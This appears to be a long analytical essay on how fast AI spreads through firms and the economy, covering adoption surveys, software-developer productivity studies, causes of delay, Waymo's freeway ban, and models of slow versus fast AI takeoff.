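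Layoff counts are an imperfect measure of jobs lost to AI because they depend on the reasons companies give. Economists at Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that American companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count leaves out companies that stopped hiring without laying anyone off, and includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Employers' announcements also vary widely from month to month. According to Lichtenberg, they cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Goldman's model, which doesn't rely on company announcements, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

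### From more code to more software

Software developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, so they are a better test of how heavy use affects output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

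They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

| Stage of work | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
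| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, compared with more than 5 for tractors and horses, so extra code is a very poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

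For example, suppose code and human review initially matter equally to the finished product. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The extra releases may not have been worth much to users. Since mid-2025, developers have released new apps at a higher rate in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where finding users is less of a problem.

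*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

The increase had little to do with the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% after three months and nearly 100% after nine. This looks like learning by doing, but the AI models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

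It is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt it. The main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think the stricter methods miss much of an effect that grows with use.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. The newer projects used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

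Reviewing became the bottleneck, as Demirer and colleagues would predict. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company responded largely by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although this is a crude measure of quality. So a human bottleneck can ease within months if a firm is willing to let AI do that step too.

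Few other firms are likely to match these results. The firm sold software with AI features, gave its developers unlimited access to the tools and had a public target. He and colleagues suggest treating its results as an upper bound.

### Comparison with computers and the internet

The most direct way to compare AI with earlier technologies is by the share of workers who use each one on the job. In Census Bureau household surveys, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer. That share rose to about 37% in 1989 and about half in 1997. About two in five workers used the internet or email at work in 2003, eight years after the internet fully opened to commercial traffic.

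Generative AI reached a similar share sooner. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 31% of workers used it for their job two years after ChatGPT's release, and 41% did after three. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, cites research that put the share of workers using generative AI in early 2026 at 43% in the United States and about 36% in Britain.

Some of this lead comes from the choice of starting date. Firms had used other kinds of AI for years before ChatGPT. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI technologies in 2018, though these firms employed about 18% of workers. Counting from then, the share of workers at firms using AI took about seven years to rise from 18% to 32% in the winter of 2025–26, and some of that rise came from a broader survey question. But computers had also been in offices for decades by 1984,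 so an earlier starting date would make their spread look slower too.

AI was also easier to start using because it runs on computers and networks that employers had already paid for. In 1984, an employer had to buy a computer for thousands of dollars before a worker could use one.

The comparison also depends on what counts as using AI. In the November 2025 survey, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, up from 9% a year earlier. A typist who moved to a word processor in the 1980s probably used it for most of the working day. The surveys show that people started using AI at work faster than they started using computers, but not that they already use AI for as large a share of their work.

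### Broad use, deep use and the eventual curve

A rough calculation shows how so many people can use AI while so few firms notice an effect. The executives in "Firm Data on AI" used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If 41% of workers use it that much in a 40-hour week, AI is involved in about 1.5% of all working hours. Even if it doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by only about 1.5%.

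Firms can use AI much more heavily while the number of firms using it barely changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. This company would have counted as an AI user in the Census survey on both dates.

The adoption figures themselves are also too recent to show where they are heading. Three logistic curves with very different ceilings can all start at the Census figure of 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and reach 24.6% in early October 2026, the last survey before the wording changed:

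| Eventual share of firms | 10–90 lag | Late April 2026 | October 2027 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 years | 21% | 28% | 30% |
| 60% | 7 years | 21% | 34% | 56% |
| 100% | 9 years | 21% | 35% | 80% |

The three curves differ by less than one percentage point in late April 2026, which is smaller than the ordinary variation between surveys. Actual adoption was just under 20%, slightly below all three. Firms' own forecast of 28.2% by the spring of 2027 doesn't show which curve is right either, since the curve with the lowest ceiling predicts about 27% by then and the other two about 30%. The lowest ceiling should become easier to rule out by the end of 2027, but the other two curves will still be only about a point apart.

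## Which causes of delay apply to highly capable AI

Firms can rent AI by the month or pay per task, so they don't have to buy a machine, put up a building or scrap equipment that still works. Several causes that delayed the adoption of tractors and steam engines are therefore weak for firms that use AI.

How weak these causes of delay are depends on what the AI can do. The systems on sale in late 2026 do many tasks well, but people still have to set them up, give them information and check their work. A future system might do any job that a person can do remotely through a computer, including installing and supervising other AI systems.

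| Cause of delay | AI systems of late 2026 | AI that could do any remote job |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a better machine | Weak for subscriptions, stronger for costly customization | Weak, because it would need little customization |
| Threshold size | Low, except where setup and checking are expensive | Very low for office work |
| Reorganization | Strong wherever other work must change too | Weaker, but people must still agree to the changes |
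| Sunk equipment | Weak, because AI runs on existing computers | Weak for office work, stronger for factories and vehicles |
| Learning | Strong, because AI retains little of what users teach it | Weak inside a firm, but proof of safety still takes time |
| Finance | Weak for users, strong for suppliers | Weak for users, stronger for suppliers |

### Waiting, threshold size and old equipment

A farmer who bought a Fordson tractor just before a price cut was left with a machine worth much less. A firm that rents AI avoids this loss because it has nothing to resell, and the supplier updates the model remotely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than the previous version and considerably cheaper. It costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text. A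 customer already paying for the older version lost nothing by starting before the new one came out.

Waiting can still make sense when a firm must pay to fit AI to a particular job. Suppose a firm could spend $60,000 on a customized system that saves $40,000 a year. If next year's model will need only $10,000 of customization, waiting a year loses $40,000 in savings but avoids $50,000 of spending. Fast progress can therefore encourage light use of AI while delaying heavy use. That would fit the Census finding that most adopters changed nothing about their business, though many of them may have had no use for a larger system.

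Threshold size depends on the same local costs. A task that uses 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output costs $1.20 with Fable 5.2. If this saves ten minutes of an employee's time, worth $5, the firm gains $3.80. But the firm may have to spend $6,000 a year on connecting the system to its records and checking the results. It would need about 1,580 tasks a year, or 30 a week, to break even. An AI that did most of the connecting and checking itself might cut the yearly cost to $600 and the threshold to three tasks a week.

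Using this model for a task would lose money at any scale if it saved only two minutes, worth $1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Cheaper models can do some of them.

Equipment that firms have already bought is a smaller obstacle for AI, because they can rent AI and use it on their existing computers. Rented AI also has a low fixed cost, like the technologies that spread fastest in the simulations by Hornbeck and colleagues. *The pause before the gale* (Faster, Please!) argued in early 2026 that corporate customers were unlikely to abandon their old software overnight, but AI that can operate a computer through its screen can use that software too.

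OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If the newer model had a 72.6% chance of completing each task, it would complete a job of ten such tasks in a row only 4% of the time. It would have to succeed at each task about 99% of the time to complete the job 90% of the time, so for now someone usually has to watch it work.

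### Reorganization and learning

*The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) compares today's AI to early tractors, which suited wheat farms but not corn farms. Many companies still have to clean their data, redesign their workflows and move workers to the tasks where AI helps most. Rinehart cites a study of employees at Slovakia's central bank. In a simulation, reassigning them this way raised total output by more than 7%.

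AI suppliers often send people to help with these changes. *Data Points*, from the newsletter The Batch, describes the new job of "forward deployed engineer", someone who works inside a client's organization and fits AI to its workflows. An AI that could do any remote job could do most of this work, including reading the client's records, rewriting its software and adjusting the new process as problems appeared. With such a system, AT&T could have redesigned its billing far sooner, but its customers would still have had to learn to dial.

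Learning may be the largest gap between today's AI and a human employee. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told an AI researcher that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that AI could easily be trained to solve. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training process for each lab's way of preparing slides and for every other small judgment in a working day, when a human assistant can learn them all from a few corrections.

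An AI that learned this way would also have an advantage over the pineapple growers in Ghana, because its copies could share everything any of them learned. But firms might not allow that, because they don't want a supplier to pass their methods to competitors.

The firm's records may also lack some of what an AI needs to know. In Sialkot, one cutter told the researchers how well the new die worked but gave the owner a different account. An AI with access to every message in the company would have found only what the cutter told the owner. Employees who expect AI to replace them have an even stronger reason to withhold what they know.

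### Who finances the machines

When firms rent AI, the supplier has to finance the data centers before it knows how fast its customers will adopt AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the risk of buying too much computing power in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Data centers must be built or reserved a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, and a company that had committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power would go bankrupt. Amodei thought this would happen even with $800 billion of revenue.

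Anthropic therefore planned to buy less computing power than it might need. Fortune (2026) described its spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest technology companies. Uncertainty about diffusion can thus slow diffusion, since customers can't use computing power that nobody has built. A more capable AI would make the investment more attractive, but mistiming it could still be ruinous.

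### The case for continued slowness

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades, as those did.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention and innovation from diffusion, as Schumpeter did. Diffusion continues as organizations, laws and habits change around the new products. Narayanan's slides of the same title use large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. A breakthrough in invention doesn't remove the limits on innovation or diffusion.

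Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. They had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. These cases may exaggerate the delay, because an agency has no reason to adopt a complex model that predicts no better than a simple one.

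Their example from medicine is stronger. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. A more capable AI might have avoided this error, but a hospital would still have needed a trial on its own patients to find out.

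Gaining experience is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but it took more than twenty years. Companies could expand their tests only gradually because a crash can kill someone, whereas losing a practice game does no harm.

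The essay claims that impacts will be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Narayanan has since been more careful. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity makes AI's future impacts very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He argued that even then, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

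In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the main claim that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation more than progress in AI will. They also treat some of the limits as problems to fix. For example, they ask whether computer simulations and different rules could make drug testing faster, since clinical trials take years.

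### An AI that firms could hire

An obvious objection to expecting the same delays with AI is that past technologies were tools that people had to learn to use and rearrange work around, while a sufficiently capable AI would be more like a new employee. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AI with human-level abilities could join an economy immediately, in whatever way skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do.

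Patel thinks a highly capable AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. An employer can't be sure how good a job applicant is, but could order another copy of an AI that had already worked well. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, the shortage of people who know how to reorganize a firm will no longer matter.

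An AI that can substitute for a worker could fill an existing job without the firm changing much else, and could later help redesign the firm, which electric motors couldn't do for the factory. This is a strong reply to the argument from reorganization.

The comparison with immigrants also has limits. Immigrants need permission to work, and foreign doctors and lawyers often need a new license. A human employee can sign a contract, testify in court and take the blame for a mistake. Employers also hire people a few at a time, under laws and customs that already fit them, so replacing half the staff with AI would raise questions that hiring one more accountant does not. And theahura's argument is about whether any job will eventually need people, so it doesn't settle how long the change would take.

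### Does slow uptake show that AI lacks abilities?

Patel believes that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what AI can't do. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he denied that stodgy managers were the reason large companies hadn't transformed their work with AI. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast, and had found it hard to get humanlike work out of them.

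In his December essay, Patel added a test based on revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their jobs, companies would pay trillions for it. AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that, so Patel concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

He was probably right about the models of 2025, but low revenue is weak evidence for his view, because firms can ignore technology that works, as most did with the die in Sialkot. A single year's revenue is also a poor guide to a product that is growing quickly. At Anthropic's rate of growth, revenue would rise ten-thousandfold in four years, though Amodei didn't expect that rate to last.

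In reply to Patel's argument, Amodei agreed that existing AI was not close to replacing people in general, but insisted that diffusion takes time even when a product works. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An individual developer can start using it at once, and startups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

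This is better evidence than total revenue, because the tool is equally capable in both places. Amodei has an interest in blaming slow adoption on his customers rather than his product, but Patel accepted that such procedures would cause a slight slowdown. The example suggests a delay of months for a tool that needs little reorganization.

Amodei described the likely pace as "extremely fast, but not instant". He guessed that within one to three years AI would match the best human experts at work done on a computer. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five. Patel's essay had predicted that AI would need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two, and that AI might not need this ability. A model can already read about a million tokens at once, which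 would take a person days or weeks.

So they disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do the work. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, both expect AI to spread quickly once it can.

### Epoch AI's trial

The research group Epoch AI tested AI on the group's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

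*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

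These results support Patel. Epoch's staff wanted to know whether AI could do the work, had the expertise to set it up, and needed no regulator's approval, so slow diffusion can't explain why the models fell short. Weakness on well-defined problems doesn't explain it either, since Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

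The models also ranked their own work above better work by people. This is evidence against the idea that AI could install and supervise itself, because a system that can't recognize a poor result can't be relied on to correct it.

The trial covers one small organization with demanding standards. A draft that scores 82% may still save its author a lot of time. The scores may also rise quickly. If the two rounds were comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. A firm that concluded in October that AI couldn't do a job might have decided otherwise by December.

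### New firms in place of old ones

Companies that are slow to adopt AI need not delay its spread if faster ones can replace them. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) argues that a few firms that use AI well could take business from the rest. Surveys would then show few firms using AI heavily even as those firms' share of the market grew.

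Salter's rule suggests that this could happen faster in offices than it did in mills, because an accounting firm's main cost is wages, which it has to keep paying. Suppose a firm spends $100 on each tax return, of which $90 is wages and other running costs. A new firm that used AI to do the same work for $75 could charge $85. If the old firm matched that price, it would lose $5 on every return, because its running costs alone are $90. It would have to adopt AI or leave the market, but it might well survive because it could rent the same AI.

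There is still little good evidence that AI-based firms are displacing older ones. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to about $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This shows how fast a new firm can grow by selling AI, largely to existing companies, but not whether a bank or law firm staffed by AI can win customers from an established one. Software is the easiest place to look for such displacement, but the extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted had not attracted extra use.

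Productive and unproductive firms also coexist for years in many industries, so competition often works slowly. Customers may stay with a firm they know, and a new bank needs a license no matter how cheaply it can operate.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars combine capable AI with expensive equipment, risk to the public and regulation. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

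On November 11, California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

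Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people obstructing a technology safer than what it replaces. The freeway ban fits that description only partly, because the cars had made real mistakes that a better system would have avoided. The ban also shows a disadvantage of copying the same software to every car. A fault found in one car is probably present in the others, so a few incidents can stop a whole fleet, whereas the state doesn't suspect every human driver when one ignores a road closure.

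Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but proving that its mistakes are rare would still take time. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. Even a fleet that caused none would have to drive about 300 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need six years, and ten thousand would need about seven months. But a cautious regulator may not allow ten thousand cars until it has seen the evidence. A major software update could also make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

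Self-driving companies had reasons for caution besides regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo's more aggressive competitors did worse. Cruise fell behind after it lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped Waymo succeed, although four companies are too few to establish this.

### What better AI could not do alone

Better AI could remove most of the delay from customizing software, training users, redesigning office work and checking routine results. People now do this work on computers, so an AI that could do any remote job could do it too. These delays probably explain much of why only a few of the firms that use AI use it heavily.

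Other delays depend on what people allow AI to do. Some places ban AI from giving legal advice, and those bans would still apply to a more capable AI. A hospital needs to know who will pay if an AI harms a patient. The supplier could promise to pay, but its insurer would want a record of past errors before setting a price. Voters and employees can also refuse to accept AI. Narayanan warned AI researchers in July that the political backlash against AI would grow if they simply accepted that it would do much of their work.

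Physical processes also cause delays. AI might design a drug in a day, but researchers would still have to wait to see what it did to patients. Amodei noted that it took a year and a half to get COVID vaccines to everyone, and that polio persists in remote places even though a vaccine has existed for decades. Robots, power stations and data centers take time to build too, although AI could improve their designs and help plan the work.

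None of these delays has a fixed length. Legislatures can change a law within weeks, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. People who want to do harm can ignore most of the delays. As Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI.

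## What slow diffusion implies for slow and fast takeoff

Slow adoption by ordinary firms would delay some parts of an AI takeoff much more than others. A takeoff could involve three kinds of growth, and each depends on different users:

| Kind of growth | Who has to use AI | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | A few AI companies | Computing power, data and time for experiments |
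| More chips, power stations and robots | Chipmakers, builders and their suppliers | Factories, materials and years of construction |
| Higher output across the economy | Firms in most industries | Changes in millions of workplaces |

The software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software of later AI, needs the fewest users. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it could also be the fastest, because a company can put an improved system to work on its successor almost at once, while better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If AI matched the best of them and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

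A bank that takes twenty years to adopt AI holds down economic output and pays AI companies less, which leaves them less to spend on computing power. But it doesn't directly delay AI research. It doesn't directly delay chip production either, because few companies make advanced chips and most of their delays are physical.

Faster progress in AI research might not make AI much more useful to the bank. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. If skill at making code more efficient did not carry over to work such as nursing, AI software could improve faster and faster while output grew at its normal rate. They think fast progress could plausibly extend to other tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics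 and programming.

### A fixed lag and a limited rate

"Slow diffusion" can mean that use trails ability by a fixed number of years, or that use can grow only so fast. Suppose AI in full use would add 1% to output in year 0, and that this potential gain doubles every year. The table shows the actual gain if use is three years behind, and if it can rise by at most 5 percentage points of output a year:

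| Year | Potential gain | Gain with a three-year lag | Gain with a limited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| 6 | 64% | 8% | 23% |
| 9 | 512% | 64% | 38% |

The fixed lag in adoption delays growth but doesn't slow it. Once the limit on the rate of adoption applies, it keeps growth below 5% a year, however good AI becomes.

In an article that Offsetting Behaviour quotes, Citadel Securities predicted something like a limited rate of adoption. It argued that integration is costly and adoption eventually levels off, so AI's ability to improve itself does not imply that its use will also accelerate without end.

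A limit on the number of new users doesn't necessarily limit growth, however, because existing users can do more with AI, as happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. If the share of workplaces using AI rises from 20% to 25% in a year, and the gain in each workplace doubles, AI's total contribution grows to 2.5 times its previous level. Growth is capped only if something limits how much work AI does, such as a shortage of robots or of people to check its results.

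Procedures that take a set time, such as a security review or a clinical trial, are closer to a fixed lag. Most industries probably face some of each kind of delay.

### What partial automation can add

Even instant adoption would have a limited effect if AI could do only some of the work. Suppose 100 people make a product, and its tasks are needed in fixed proportions. AI takes over tasks that occupied 60 of them, at negligible cost and in any quantity. If those 60 people move to the remaining tasks, 100 people now do work that 40 did before, so output rises 2.5 times. In general, if AI does a share x of the work, output rises by at most

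1/(1 − x)

If the 60 people could not do the remaining tasks, output would not rise, because the other 40 would still produce as much as before.

Here x is the share of work that AI *does*. If AI could do 60% of the work but firms used it for only a tenth of that, x would be 6% and the gain would be at most about 6%.

The limit is higher if plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives a formula for this case. With his best guess about how easily tasks substitute for each other, and unlimited AI, the maximum gain is the cube of the fixed-proportions figure:

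| Share of work AI does | Output, fixed proportions | Output, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

These are ceilings for an economy with no machinery. In Davidson's full model, machines do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output about sixfold if the stock of machines stayed the same.

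In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a less optimistic assumption about substitution. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and call the scarce tasks "weak links". In one example, AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, yet output rises by less than 20%.

That example leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the workforce there, the same assumptions would give a much larger gain, about 48%. How soon the economy gets that extra gain depends on how quickly workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician, and that delay is also a kind of diffusion lag.

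### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's

Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff because weaker versions of a technology usually come first, and people use them. He argues that before AI can double world output in a year, there will be AI that can make output grow by perhaps 50% a year. Many companies are competing to build and sell useful AI, so they are unlikely to pass up such a large profit until something far better appears.

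Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, expects a faster takeoff. He points out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, but only humans developed science and industry. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where a small change in conditions can turn a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself. On this view, a very strong system could come shortly after the last weak one, leaving little time to profit from the weak one.

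Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would develop over decades like industrial technology, with each invention making others possible. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but has put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

Both arguments are mainly about how smoothly AI's abilities will improve, but Christiano's prediction also depends on firms using the earlier systems soon after they appear. Suppose AI companies take two years to get from a system that could raise growth to 50% to one that could double output in a year. If firms take three years to put each system to use, the stronger system will exist before the weaker one has had its main effect on output. People watching economic statistics would then have had no warning of the stronger system, even though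 AI had improved as smoothly as Christiano expects.

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A fixed lag in adoption does not change the result, because it only moves the whole curve to a later date. A limit on the rate of adoption can change it, and a small difference in the rate may be enough. *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* gives an example in which human output stays constant and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100% to 300% of the human level. Over the previous four years, total output grew by about 98%, just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If slower adoption held AI's growth to 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow.

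Slow diffusion is weak evidence about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right, because it would weaken Christiano's forecast of early economic effects without supporting Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump in ability.

### How models of takeoff treat deployment

Davidson's model estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He assumes better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable, and guesses that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much of the two combined. The model simulates how quickly research and spending would produce that increase.

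With Davidson's best guesses, the gap takes about 12 years to close if AI doesn't help, and about 5 if AI automates more and more work in research and the wider economy. A simulation that varies the assumptions gives a median of about 3 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

In the model, AI does tasks soon after it becomes able to, and Davidson lists the missing deployment delays among the model's limitations. When he adjusted by judgment for these delays and for the chance of sudden breakthroughs, his median stayed at 3 years but his 90th percentile rose to 20. The 5-year figure also depends on people using AI, since closing the gap without its help takes more than twice as long. The model treats AI's help with software research, hardware research and the wider economy separately, but the 12-year and 5-year figures combine all three, so they don't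 show how much a delay confined to ordinary firms would matter.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects AI development to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and research, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes the cost of expanding computing equipment and other capital too quickly, so it represents some of the delay in building data centers and factories. It has no separate step in which firms learn about AI or reorganize around it. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

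Epoch AI designed GATE for comparing scenarios, so its forecasts depend heavily on what the user enters. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers: they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they all leave the workforce for good. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much computing power automation will need, which would tend to reduce investment.

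Jones and Tonetti's model also has no explicit adoption delay. Firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. Past delays enter the model through its data. To measure how much work was automated in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the automated share of a long list of tasks, allowing for how many producers had adopted each method. A machine that farmers were slow to buy therefore appears in the data as slow automation.

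They run the model with two sets of assumptions. In one, machines everywhere get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry:

| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
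| Eventual result | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Explosive growth before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

These figures are from the March 2026 version. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) described a fastest scenario with 13% growth by 2040, which probably comes from a later version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

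The disagreement is partly about whether past automation is a good guide. If AI removes some of the delays that held back earlier machines, a model fitted to those machines will underestimate how fast AI spreads. But even if every firm used AI as soon as it was profitable, the weak links, meaning the tasks AI could not do, would still limit output.

### AI's share of AI research

AI companies have adopted AI much faster than other firms have. They know how it works, can often measure whether it has helped, and risk falling behind competitors if they don't use it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

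Anthropic has published more detailed figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By September it was above 90%, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

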